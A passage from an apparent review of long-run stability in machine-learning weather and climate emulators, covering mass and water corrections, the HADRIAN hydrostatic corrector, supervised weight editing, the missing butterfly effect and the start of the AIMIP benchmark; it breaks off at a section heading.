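Here pₛ is the surface pressure that the network predicts, p_dry is the part of it due to dry air, and the angle brackets mean a global average. Suppose the average surface pressure is 985.00 hPa, with 2.40 hPa from water vapor and 982.60 hPa from dry air. Six hours later the network predicts 985.02 hPa with the same amount of water. Dry air cannot have gained 0.02 hPa, so the corrector subtracts 0.02 hPa from every grid cell. This doesn't change the pressure differences between cells, which drive the wind. An error of 0.02 hPa at every step would add up to 29 hPa in a year, about 3% of the atmosphere.

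Rainfall comes next. Water that evaporates must either fall again or stay in the air, so the corrector rescales the predicted rainfall P to match the evaporation E and the change in the air's water content W:

P′ = P · ⟨E − ΔW/Δt⟩ / ⟨P⟩

Suppose evaporation averages 3.00 mm per day and the water in the air grows by 0.01 mm over the six hours, a rate of 0.04 mm per day. Rainfall must then average 2.96 mm per day. If the network predicts 2.90 mm, the corrector multiplies the rain in every cell by 2.96/2.90, or about 1.02. Finally, the corrector balances the water in each column of air by attributing any remaining difference to moisture that the wind carried in or out.

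Of these two adjustments, only the one to pressure directly affects a rollout, because pressure is fed back into the network at the next step. Rainfall is only an output, so rescaling it balances the budget but doesn't stop the air from growing steadily wetter. The rescaling can still help indirectly, because Watt-Meyer and colleagues apply the corrections before computing the loss, so the network learns with them in place.

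For the 1,000-year run, Watt-Meyer and colleagues averaged SST, sea ice and CO2 over 1990 to 2020 and fed ACE2 the same average year repeatedly. They saw no sign of instability. The average climate was nearly identical from one century to the next, the total water in the air did not drift, and the size of the seasonal cycle did not change. This is strong evidence that the model does not slowly drift by itself under these conditions. This was an easy test, though, because every step reset the ocean surface to values from the middle of the training range.

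The corrections probably explain only part of ACE2's stability. The first ACE ran for 100 years without them, although the size of its seasonal cycle fluctuated. ACE2 also uses the SFNO architecture, which Lehmann and colleagues found stable for two years without a corrector. ACE2 does not conserve energy, which matters more once CO2 changes. Training takes the most computation. It took four and a half days on eight graphics processors for each of the four copies.

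### Keeping the equations of motion

NeuralGCM's solver keeps adjusting wind and pressure to each other, so its equations supply some balances that an emulator has to learn. One is geostrophic balance, the near-cancellation between the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation that sets the large-scale wind outside the tropics. When Kochkov and colleagues compared how well the models reproduced the vertical structure of that wind, GraphCast's error grew with forecast length, while NeuralGCM's grew slightly in the first few days and then stopped changing. The energy in NeuralGCM's small-scale waves also stayed roughly constant, though its forecasts were blurrier than those of a physics-based model.

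However, the solver brings back an old constraint on the time step, because it becomes numerically unstable if the step is too long for the winds and waves on its grid. It therefore needs many short steps where an emulator takes one. It also does not guarantee a stable run. Of 37 two-year runs with a 1.4-degree version, 35 finished. Of 37 runs with a 2.8-degree version and prescribed SST, 22 lasted 40 years. If the risk of failure were the same every year, this would imply a risk of about 1.3% per year, and a two-year test of 37 such runs would produce about one failure. Kochkov and colleagues based their 40-year climate results on only the 22 runs that finished.

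In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) trained a later, far more stable version of NeuralGCM on a 2.8-degree grid, partly using satellite measurements of rainfall. All 37 of their 20-year runs finished, as did 731 of 732 runs of 22 years. They trained some 50 to 100 models to find ones that were reliably stable. Although they improved their method along the way, they expect that finding another equally stable model would still take tens of attempts. They chose the coarse grid partly because stability over decades is harder to achieve on a finer one.

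In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang (2025) found that the same public model drifted and eventually became unstable on three types of Nvidia graphics processor, and had to move the runs to one of Google's own chips. Stability also depended on the sea surface temperature (SST). The model could become unstable with the average SST for 1981 to 2014 plus 2 K. With the average SST for 2000 to 2020, which better matches the model's training years, ten-year runs were stable with or without the extra 2 K.

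Different processors round arithmetic slightly differently. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these differences should change only which storms occur. If they also determine whether a run stays stable, the model is probably close to instability, and selecting from 50 to 100 candidates may have found one that happens to be stable under the selection conditions. Zhang's report is not conclusive, because drift on one family of chips could also come from a systematic difference in precision. Either way, users should repeat the stability test on their own hardware and with their own SST.

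### Longer rollouts in training, noise and generative models

Networks learn from true states but run on their own output, a mismatch that Zhou, Wikner and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems*, list among the well-studied causes of failure. The obvious remedy is to train over several steps, as the developers of AIFS did. In the simple formula, the error after K steps is

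ε · (1 + a + a² + … + aᴷ⁻¹)

When a network is trained on a single step (K = 1), the error is just ε, the error each step adds, so training can't constrain a, the factor by which each step multiplies existing error. With K = 20, or five days, a network with a = 1.01 has an error 10% larger than one with a = 1, and training can penalize the difference. With the two steps used to train ACE2, the difference is 0.5%.

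Longer training rollouts were essential for NeuralGCM. Kochkov and colleagues lengthened them gradually from six hours to as much as five days, because early in training the models were neither accurate over several days nor stable in long runs. But the length of the training rollout does not determine stability on its own. GraphCast and AIFS trained on three-day rollouts and still break down within two years, whereas ACE2 trained on 12-hour rollouts and ran for 1,000 simulated years.

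Longer rollouts also make blurring worse under a squared-error loss, because the positions of small features become harder to predict with each day. Kochkov and colleagues addressed this in the deterministic NeuralGCM by combining three losses. The first is a squared error that excludes more of the short waves as the forecast gets longer. The second compares the amount of energy at each wavelength, regardless of the waves' positions, and the third penalizes average bias. They credit this combination with letting models trained on three-day rollouts run for years to decades.

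Another way to avoid blurring is to feed the network random noise and score a small set of forecasts together. The stochastic NeuralGCM trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two forecasts from different noise and y is what happened. Suppose the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A network that always predicts the average, 0, has a CRPS of 1. One that picks +1 or −1 at random is off by 1 on average, but the second term takes away a half, so it scores 0.5, which is better. Squared error ranks them the other way round, with 1 for the constant forecast and 2 for the random one. The cost is modest, since two forecasts per training example are enough.

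Generative models that start from noise and refine it in many small steps learn the whole distribution of possible next states. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which such models stay stable for longer than deterministic ones. Nobody knows exactly why, but one hypothesis is that the fresh noise at each step restores small-scale waves that would otherwise fade. In Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, which included ten-year emulations of a simplified climate model, a variant that starts from the current state instead of pure noise had the smallest average biases. All such models run more slowly than deterministic ones, sometimes by orders of magnitude, because each step of the rollout takes many passes through the network.

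Using random noise in a model does not guarantee stable rollouts either. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 takes random input at every step, and Wang and colleagues saw it fail in every uncorrected two-year run. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that generates each state from noise, failed in its tenth month. Training models this way may well address blurring, but these two failed for a different reason.

### Correcting the state during the run

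Wang and colleagues found that when predictions violate a basic relation between pressure, height and temperature, the mismatch is the cause, or at least a reliable symptom, of instability in long rollouts. Their method, HADRIAN, dates from November 2026 and does not change the trained model. It checks each prediction for this mismatch and, once the mismatch gets too large, corrects every state before feeding it back into the model.

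At any height, the air pressure supports the weight of the air above. This is hydrostatic balance, dp/dz = −ρg, with p the pressure, z the height, ρ the density and g gravity. For moist air the gas law reads p = ρR_dT_v, where R_d is the gas constant of dry air. The virtual temperature T_v = T(1 + 0.608q) is the actual temperature with a small increase for the humidity q, because moist air is lighter than dry air. Substituting for ρ gives

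g dz = −R_d T_v d(ln p)

Integrating from a lower pressure level k + 1 up to the next level k gives the thickness of the layer between them:

Φₖ − Φₖ₊₁ = R_d · T̄_v · ln(pₖ₊₁/pₖ)

where Φ is the geopotential, roughly height times gravity, and T̄_v is the layer's average virtual temperature. A warm layer is thick and a cold one is thin.

FourCastNet 3 predicts geopotential, temperature and humidity as separate outputs on 13 pressure levels, with nothing to tie them together. Each prediction therefore gives two values for the thickness of every layer. The hydrostatic residual is the difference between them, with the layer's average temperature taken from the levels above and below:

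rₖ = R_d · ½(T_v,ₖ + T_v,ₖ₊₁) · ln(pₖ₊₁/pₖ) − (Φₖ − Φₖ₊₁)

In the lower stratospheric layer between 100 and 50 hPa, for example, R_d ln 2 is about 199 m²/s² per kelvin, so an average temperature of 205 K implies a thickness of about 4,160 m. If the predicted heights are only 4,080 m apart, the residual is 80 m, equivalent to a temperature error of 3.9 K. In the tropics, the median run had a mismatch of that size in this layer when it triggered the alarm. The mismatch in ERA5 on the same dates was 1.6 K. It isn't zero because the average of two levels only approximates the average of the layer.

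HADRIAN combines the residuals of all layers and grid points into one root-mean-square value and raises an alarm when it exceeds 157 m²/s², equivalent to 16 m of height. The highest daily value in ERA5 between 2000 and 2015 is 145 m²/s². Wang and colleagues ran FourCastNet 3 from four dates in 2021 with five random seeds each. All 20 runs crossed the threshold at least 58 days before they ended in a numerical error, and the median lead time was 66 days. When they crossed it, the median global temperature was still within 0.2 K of ERA5, both near the surface and at 100 hPa.

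The 66 days overstate how much usable simulation is left, because the global surface temperature was typically more than 10 K off after 29 days. All 20 runs failed, so they can't show how often the alarm would go off in a healthy run. Results from other models suggest that the alarm responds to only one kind of error. Aurora crosses the threshold after 351 days without failing. Pangu-Weather never crosses it, even though its whole atmosphere cools and its seasons fade, because its heights and temperatures fall together. SFNO never crosses it either, though its Arctic stratosphere becomes 19 to 31 K too warm in winter.

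Once the alarm is triggered, HADRIAN makes three corrections at every step. Hydrostatic adjustment leaves the predicted temperature and humidity unchanged and moves the geopotential between 50 and 300 hPa up to a tenth of the way towards the values they imply, allowing for the residual that ERA5 normally has in that place and month. It moves the geopotential by at most 25 m²/s², equivalent to a height of about 2.5 m. In effect, it multiplies *a* for errors in hydrostatic balance by 0.9 or slightly more. A wind limiter weakens a jet that sometimes forms at 50 hPa over the tropics, and a surface limiter pulls back the average temperature of any latitude band that leaves its usual seasonal range.

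All 40 corrected runs, 20 started in 2021 and 20 in 2023, lasted the full two years, while all 40 uncorrected controls failed. The controls started from the same weather with the same seeds and were identical to the corrected runs until the alarm, so the correction must have caused the difference. The corrected runs averaged 0.14 K too cold for the 2021 starts and 0.44 K too cold for the 2023 starts. They kept 93 to 97% of ERA5's storm activity and most of its fine detail, so blurring does not explain their stability. The correction adds about 8% to the computation for each step.

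Five further runs, started from January 2017, continued for 50 years without blowing up, and their global temperatures showed no visible drift. Wang and colleagues ran no uncorrected controls from that date, so these runs test how long the corrected model stays stable but don't isolate the effect of the correction. Uncorrected runs would still have been very unlikely to last 50 years, since all 40 earlier controls failed within two.

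Wang and colleagues built preliminary versions of HADRIAN for five other models, with different limits for each. The table compares single two-year runs starting on 15 November 2021.

| Model | Without correction | With HADRIAN |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Strong Arctic warming; surface temperatures leave the physical range after 414 days | Stays within the range for two years, but too cold on average |
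| GenCast | Fails in the tenth month | Follows the seasons for about 20 months, then cools sharply |
| Aurora | Stable but too cold | Smaller cold bias in the second year |
| AIFS | Extremes leave the physical range after 38 days; late warming in Antarctica | Extremes leave the range after 446 days; Arctic too cold in the final months |
| FuXi | Global surface temperature 1.0 K too low after a year | 12.9 K too low after a year |

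FuXi's forecasts get worse over long rollouts because several errors develop at once, including errors in the balance between wind and pressure and in the total mass of air. Correcting one does not fix the others.

### Does the correction hold the run near the past climate?

HADRIAN's alarm threshold, limits and target for the residual all come from the years 2000 to 2015. It is therefore open to the objection that a run will look plausible, whether or not the model works, if a corrector keeps pushing it back towards the weather of those years.

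For FourCastNet 3, experiments with parts of HADRIAN switched off suggest that stability comes mainly from hydrostatic adjustment rather than the limiters. Without hydrostatic adjustment, all 20 runs failed even with the limiters on, typically only 12 or 13 days later than with no correction. When only the surface limiter was removed, none of the 20 failed, and the global surface temperature rose by just 0.05 K. Hydrostatic adjustment does use a climatological target, but that target is only the small mismatch in ERA5 itself, and the adjustment does not change temperature or wind.

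The wind limiter switched on in 12 runs, and all 12 failed without it. But it switches on only when the average wind around a latitude circle in the tropics reaches 80 m/s, and the highest such average from 2000 to 2015 was 17 m/s. In the median corrected run, it was active for 2.7% of the steps after the alarm. This suggests that the limiter mainly stops runaway winds and does little to shape the simulated climate.

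The surface limiter affects the run more than its wide limits suggest. In the median run, it changed the state on 34% of steps after the alarm. Judging by how rarely ERA5 leaves those limits, at most about 2% of real states would have triggered it. The limiter mainly prevents Northern Hemisphere land from becoming about 0.2 K too warm. In a warming climate, it could also remove part of the real warming.

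The objection is stronger for the other models. In GraphCast, HADRIAN confines air temperature over the ocean to its historical range from the first step. In AIFS, it nudges the average thickness of the layer between 1000 and 300 hPa towards its past values. Because the formula above ties thickness to temperature, this comes close to prescribing how warm the lower atmosphere is. GenCast with hydrostatic adjustment alone stopped after 157 days, sooner than with no correction, so the climatological limits must account for much of its 20 good months. Each setting was run only once, so these results are only suggestive.

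Wang and colleagues say that the corrected FourCastNet 3 represents a stationary climate and cannot follow a changing one. The model does not take SST as input, and its long runs were colder than ERA5 from 2023 to 2025. HADRIAN therefore keeps the model running for a sound physical reason, but only in a stationary climate. A corrected model that takes SST as input would be a fairer test of whether the method can work in a warming climate.

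### Editing the weights

A corrector has to act at every step of a run, but another recent idea is to repair the network once by editing its weights. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, used AI agents to do this on released models under human supervision. The agents scaled groups of weights up or down, recorded their predictions before running tests, and checked each other's results.

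They first mapped what each group of weights does. In a typical test they multiplied a group by 0.9 and compared the effect on the next forecast step with that of a random change of the same size. The scaling had a clearly larger effect than the random change in 9 of 20 model components, about the same effect in 6 and a smaller one in 5. The map was a poor guide to climate, since only 12 of 41 predictions about year-long ACE2 runs came true. After a year, random changes typically shifted the average climate about as much as deliberate ones. The useful edits came from tracing a particular fault to particular weights.

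The 1.4-degree stochastic NeuralGCM, which its developers consider reliable for about six months, broke down after about four in the first runs by Pantiukhin and colleagues. Winds near the top of the model had begun to converge and spread apart violently. The agents found that the learned part of the model was amplifying these disturbances through six columns of weights in its last layer, which update the wind on the three highest levels. Setting those columns to zero drove wind speeds above 150 m/s, but halving them kept the winds under control for a year. Three random changes of the same size to the same columns all failed within 110 days, so the direction of the edit mattered.

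Halving the columns did not stop a slow upward drift in surface pressure. Pantiukhin and colleagues therefore added a correction from NeuralGCM's developers, which holds the global average of the logarithm of surface pressure fixed, much as ACE2 keeps its amount of dry air fixed. That correction alone had not prevented the breakdown. With both changes, all six runs stayed within broad limits on monthly global averages for 20 years, while no unedited run did so for more than four years. Pantiukhin and colleagues chose these limits after seeing the runs, and they were broad: the global average temperature at about 1.5 km could range from 200 to 320 K. Over five years, most edited runs had a temperature error of about 0.5 K at that height, but one developed a persistently cold Arctic vortex and reached 1.05 K.

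Two other edits reduced biases in models that were already stable. In DLESyM, changing ocean weights cut the error in global near-surface temperature by 35 to 38% across five multi-year runs. In Pangu-Weather, changing the weights that produce near-surface temperature reduced the average cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 K. All of these tests used periods in the models' training data, so the edits might help less in other years. Editing avoids retraining, but each fix applies to one fault in one released version, and finding it takes many long test runs.

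## What a stable simulation can still get wrong

A simulation can run for centuries without blowing up or drifting and still behave unlike the real atmosphere. Stability tests check for impossible values and misplaced seasons, but they don't measure how quickly two nearly identical runs diverge or whether slow wind cycles have the right period. Researchers have found both kinds of error in models that pass these tests.

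### The butterfly effect in its strict sense

Strictly, the "butterfly effect" means that smaller initial errors grow faster, so no improvement in the starting data can extend a forecast beyond a certain date. People often use the term more loosely for any small change that alters the weather later.

If errors grew at a constant rate λ, an initial error ε would reach the size E at which a forecast becomes useless after a time

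T = (1/λ) · ln(E/ε)

If errors doubled every 1.5 to 2 days however small they were, starting data 1,000 times as accurate would extend a forecast by 15 to 20 days, and each further factor of 1,000 would add as much again, without limit. But very small errors start in small eddies, which change quickly. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large falls to 63% with each halving of the size. If the last step, to the large eddies, takes a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the large ones in a finite time, τ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …), or about 2.7τ.

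Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny errors spread through the atmosphere. The errors grow very quickly in thunderstorms, and within 6 to 12 hours two forecasts have completely different clouds. Gravity waves and the outflow from cloud tops spread the differences over a wider area. The large-scale flow then amplifies them until, after about two weeks, even the planet-sized waves in the two forecasts have nothing in common.

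Selz and Craig tested whether learned models do the same by running small ensembles whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather data. In ICON, a German physics-based model run on a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences in wind grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. None of the six learned models reproduced this consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth at all. GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast showed some, but as noise scattered over the globe rather than growth where it was raining. Much of the noise came from rounding on graphics processors. When the models ran on an ordinary processor, the noise vanished from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and shrank to about a fifth in GraphCast.

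These models are still chaotic, and after two days all of them amplified differences at about ICON's rate. They lack only the faster growth of very small differences, and therefore the limit on prediction that it causes. ICON's limit was 12 to 13 days by Selz and Craig's chosen threshold, whereas for the models without noise, every improvement in the starting data kept adding the same amount of prediction time. Selz and Craig had already found this in Pangu-Weather in 2023, and LMU Munich, Craig's university, warned that the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

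### Networks that predict the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training pairs of networks on the same data, with the same architecture and loss function. One network in each pair learned to predict the weather 24 hours later, and the other learned to predict it 24 hours earlier.

The backward network should fail, because friction and mixing destroy information. When heat spreads along a rod, for example, a temperature ripple of wavenumber k shrinks in a time t by the factor

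exp(−κk²t)

where κ is the diffusivity. Running the equation backward multiplies the ripple by exp(+κk²t) instead. If a ripple would have faded to a millionth of its height, any error in it becomes a million times larger on the way back, and the finest ripples are the worst affected. Simulations that step such equations backward blow up almost at once.

On ERA5, the backward network's maps of 500 hPa height remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network, where "useful" means a correlation above 0.6 with the real departures from the average for the date. The gap was wider for networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. It was also generally wider in the tropics, where stronger heating and dissipation make the atmosphere less reversible. Neither the forward nor the backward networks had a butterfly effect,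 and small differences grew at nearly the same rate in both directions.

The networks can predict the past, despite the apparent conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, because they have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that loses less information. That system is still somewhat irreversible, and in preliminary tests, long backward runs ended in unstable or unphysical states.

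ERA5 leaves out too much of the real atmosphere to show where this smoothness comes from. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore turned to the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, in which the training data can include everything. It has eight slow variables X in a ring, which stand for the large-scale flow, and 32 fast variables Y attached to each of them, which stand for small-scale processes. With the settings they used, the equations are

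dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 · Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 · Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

The products pass energy around the ring, 20 is a constant forcing, and the terms −X and −10Y act as friction, which is ten times stronger on the small scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss. Half ran forward in time and half ran backward. Their inputs were either X alone or both X and Y, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the numerical solver.

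The networks given only X, at the longest interval, behaved like data-driven weather models. They made good forecasts and usable predictions of the past, and had no butterfly effect. The networks given X and Y at every solver step behaved much more like the equations. Tiny differences grew explosively, and the backward network blew up. The forward network's errors in X were about seven times as large as those of the forward network given only X.

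The difference in skill comes from how fast tiny errors grow. In the network trained on coarse data, small errors in X grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The network had learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, but it lacked the fast variables, which would have amplified its errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is a major reason why learned weather models forecast so well.

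Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which Huawei released as four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 to 2.0 days. Small differences also began to grow quickly, starting at the smallest scales and spreading to larger ones, as they should. The researchers call this growth only "butterfly-like" because it was not always fastest where it was raining, its small-scale differences exceeded ERA5's own variability, and some of it came from instabilities near the poles.

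The loss of skill may also come from accumulated error, because a two-day forecast takes the 24-hour network two steps and the one-hour network 48, and every step adds a new error. The Pangu-Weather results alone don't distinguish this effect from that of finer data. The Lorenz 96 results are more convincing, because networks given only X mostly kept their smooth behavior even at the solver's own short step.

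### Is the missing butterfly effect a defect?

Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider coarse training data a benefit for forecasting large-scale weather some days ahead, but a defect for representing the physics of the atmosphere. Many physics-based models similarly leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and hardly affect the weather. The researchers think the defect probably has its most serious consequences in long climate runs, because small, fast processes, unlike sound waves, matter for climate.

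Selz and Craig blame different properties of the training data. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses are estimates with errors about 1,000 times as large as the disturbances in the experiment. Minimizing either squared or absolute error pushes forecasts toward the middle of the possible outcomes, so a network trained on these data should give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states, whatever its architecture.

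Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that data from PlaSim and Lorenz 96 contain no observational errors, yet networks trained on coarse versions of those data also lack the butterfly effect. Squared-error training can't be the main cause either, because networks trained that way did show butterfly-like error growth once their data were complete. This is a strong argument that coarse data are enough to remove the effect, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from errors in ERA5, and a finer reanalysis would still contain such errors. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the problem partly to the analyses.

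Whether a model reproduces the butterfly effect hardly matters for today's forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that starting errors would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the effect dominated. It probably doesn't matter much for the average climate of a long run either, since runs from clearly different starting weather diverge anyway. The loss of small-scale processes from the training data is more worrying, because it may have other effects. This loss may result partly from methods used to keep models stable. Beucler and colleagues note that long time steps and training over several steps help to stabilize rollouts but can suppress small-scale variation.

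### Winds, waves and slow cycles

The most thorough test of the circulation in long runs comes from Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator*. They ran ACE2 and the 2.8-degree NeuralGCM 37 times each from 1980 into the 2020s, with observed SST and sea ice. Every run finished, and they compared the results with ERA5 and with physics-based models in the same AMIP setup.

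| Feature | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of tropical rain, days to weeks | Good, but the fastest are too weak | Good, but the fastest are too weak | The example shown has weaker slow pulses |
| Storms and the jet stream in the southern mid-latitudes | Right pattern, too weak | Right pattern, slightly too strong | The example shown has the right pattern but is too weak |
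| Reversal of stratospheric winds, 28 months | No regular cycle | Stuck in one direction | Some have the right period, but too weak a cycle |
| Shifts of the southern jet, 150 days | No consistent cycle | No consistent cycle | No consistent cycle |

Both learned models do well on processes that last days or weeks and poorly on cycles that last months or years. One such cycle is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a 28-month cycle in which the wind about 20 km above the equator blows from the east for roughly a year, then from the west. ACE2 produces a realistic range of wind speeds, about 40 m/s, so checking the range alone would not reveal that none of the 37 runs had a regular cycle.

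NeuralGCM usually settled into persistent easterly or westerly winds, often depending on the initial wind direction. Two of the eight runs with westerlies suddenly switched to easterlies after three decades of simulation, one in 2011 and the other in 2015.

Training on short forecasts may be one cause. A 40 m/s change in wind over 14 months amounts to about 0.02 m/s per six-hour step, which is so much smaller than ordinary weather changes that missing it barely increases the training loss. Another possible cause is that both models represent the stratosphere crudely. ACE2 has a single layer for it, and NeuralGCM's loss function covers only four levels there. Baxter and colleagues could not tell which cause matters more. Physics-based models have long had trouble with the same cycle, which depends on small waves rising from below.

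The 150-day cycle involves the Southern Annular Mode, a shift of the Southern Hemisphere's jet stream toward the pole or the equator. NeuralGCM accurately reproduces how long a shift lasts, but its runs have no consistent peak at 150 days. The peak in ERA5 might be due to chance, because ERA5 covers only one history, but theory also predicts the period, which makes chance less likely.

The results were the same in the training years and in years withheld from training. Surprisingly, the hybrid was not clearly better than the emulator even though its solver contains the equations of motion, so including those equations evidently does not guarantee that a model will reproduce the slow cycles.

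A stable simulation can also get averages wrong. Zhang found that ACE2's southern jet covers too narrow a band of latitudes. ACE2 also makes clear errors in the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator, flows toward the poles and sinks in the subtropics. Zhang suggests that the average north–south wind is hard to learn because it varies little in the tropics. ACE2's average rainfall is still realistic. In the real atmosphere, the Hadley circulation supplies much of the moisture for tropical rain, but ACE2 predicts rain and wind as separate outputs. Its corrector balances the water budget without calculating how much moisture the predicted wind would carry, so realistic rainfall is only weak evidence that the circulation is right.

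A model whose output is too smooth also loses detail in its rainfall. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of rainfall patterns at the smallest scales a one-degree grid can represent. ACE2 kept 36% of the strength in ERA5, while its successor, ACE2.5-ERA5, which they released in November, kept 86%. ACE2.5-ERA5 takes random noise as input and is trained on a version of the CRPS with an added term for errors at each wavelength.

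Such comparisons depend heavily on the reference data, as tropical cyclone counts show. ACE2 produced 66 cyclones a year from 2001 to 2010, 30% more than the 51 in its training data. A six-hourly version of ACE2.5-ERA5 produced 60, 8% fewer than the 65 in its training data. Both sets of training data come from ERA5 for the same years. Their counts differ because the developers used different methods to convert ERA5 to a one-degree grid, and one method disturbs the pressure patterns that the storm-tracking software uses to detect cyclones.

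### A change of state in year 506

These faults are present throughout a run, but a model can also behave well for centuries and then change. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, 2026) trained a relative of ACE2 called ACE2S-SHiELD+ on SHiELD output. They coupled it to a slab ocean, a layer of water that warms and cools but has no simulated currents. They then ran it for 1,000 years in each of four climates, with CO2 concentrations from the 1997 level to four times that.

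Three of the runs were stable, but in the other, the north–south wind in the stratosphere fluctuated in year 506. The average amount of water in the stratosphere dropped to nearly zero within a year. Global near-surface temperature then rose by 1.6 K over about eight years, although the forcing had not changed. All the values stayed finite, so the run would have passed a test for numerical failure.

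Nobody yet knows the cause. Clark and colleagues suspected two new features of the model, training data with randomly varying CO2 and a rule that conserves energy, but versions without them suggest that neither is mainly responsible. An older model, ACE2-SOM, completed 1,000 years in all four climates. The warming does not look like a physical response to the drying, because water vapor in the stratosphere is a greenhouse gas and losing it should cool the surface slightly. It seems more likely that the dry stratosphere was unlike anything in the training data and that the network then got the radiation wrong. The slab ocean let the surface warm in response. With prescribed SST, most of the surface could not have warmed, and the event might have gone unnoticed outside the stratosphere.

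The four runs contain one such event in about 3,500 simulated years, counting the affected run only up to the event. If the risk were constant at that rate, a 100-year test would have a 3% chance of catching such an event, and even a 1,000-year test would miss it about three times out of four. A single event gives only a rough idea of the true risk. Still, anyone who counts rare extremes over thousands of simulated years should check that no run has changed state, including in layers the study does not otherwise use.

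### What ensembles and thousand-year runs can test

Large ensembles help only if their members differ from one another by the right amount. McGibbon and colleagues checked this in ACE2.5-ERA5 with a rank test. Sorting nine temperature forecasts for the same place and day from coldest to warmest creates ten slots where the real temperature can fall: below all nine, above all nine, or in one of the eight gaps between them. If the real temperature behaves statistically like another member, it should fall in each slot in 10% of cases. It falls in the two outer slots too often if the ensemble has too little spread, and too often at one end if the ensemble is biased.

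In forecasts from 52 dates in 2020, the ten slots filled almost evenly. From the third day onward, the ensemble's spread was within 4% of the typical error of its average.

The model's runs had a good spread over ten days, but the same test gave a worse result for whole years. McGibbon and colleagues ran the model three times from 1940 to 2025 with observed SST, so each year's observed global average temperature could rank in any of four positions relative to the runs. It was above all three far too often, and for ACE2 it was below all three too often. The researchers conclude that both models underestimate year-to-year variability, and that the spread between runs should not yet be used to measure uncertainty about climate. A small constant bias could also put the observed value at one end too often, and three runs make a coarse test.

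A model that forecasts weather more accurately can still simulate climate less accurately. A version of ACE2.5-ERA5 with layers twice as wide had a smaller day-five error in 500 hPa height (28 m instead of 32 m), but its error in ten-year average temperature was about three times as large (0.59 K instead of 0.20 K). Longer training also improved the forecasts, but it gave some copies of the model large biases in multi-decade runs. These biases did not appear in the five-year runs used for routine checks.

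Like ACE2, ACE2.5-ERA5 is very steady. McGibbon and colleagues repeated the 1,000-year test, giving the model the average forcing for 1991 to 2020 every year. Total water in the air, which averages about 24 mm, drifted by less than 0.05 mm over the run. All four copies they trained from different random weights were also stable.

A 1,000-year run under constant forcing tests only whether the model remains stable. It measures the model's average climate very precisely under that forcing, but provides no information about how the climate would respond if the forcing changed. A model that produced typical weather for the date, regardless of the ocean state or CO2, would pass the same test. Aurora's response to a false date suggests that such behavior is plausible.

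ACE2.5-ERA5 responds wrongly when its forcing changes. It has the same fault as ACE2 when CO2 stays at its 1940 level while SST rises as observed. The global warming trend from 1980 to 2019 fell to roughly half of that in ERA5, mainly because the land stayed much too cool. Running the model for more years under a repeating cycle would not have revealed this.

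## Testing models against the historical record

Over the past few decades, the ocean warmed, sea ice shrank and El Niño came and went. Running a model through those decades can therefore test whether its atmosphere responds to a changing ocean as the real one did, which a run under constant forcing cannot. For this test, the modeler does an AMIP run and compares the simulated climate with the recorded one.

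Developers usually test their own models against the historical record, choosing their own training years and scores. In AIMIP Phase 1, published in May 2026, Henn and colleagues ran the same test on eight models.

### The AIMIP protocol

Modelers could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each run starts in October 1978 and ends in December 2024, with three months of spin-up followed by the 36 training years and ten test years (2015 to 2024). The models receive sunlight, plus monthly SST and sea ice derived from ERA5, but not CO2, because a network could infer the date from its steady rise. The five runs of each model mostly differ in their starting weather or random noise, so their spread gives some idea of internal variability.

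Six groups submitted eight entries. ACE2.1-ERA5 is a version of ACE2 retrained without CO2, and cBottle-1.3 and DLESyM are close relatives of the models described earlier. MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, steps forward a month at a time. ArchesWeatherGen builds on the forecasts of ArchesWeather, and NeuralGCM-HRD adds finer detail to the same underlying simulation as NeuralGCM, so the eight entries are closer to six independent models. Henn and colleagues used the atmosphere of GFDL-CM4, a climate model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, as a physics-based comparison. They had one run, which ends in 2014.

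### How the eight models did

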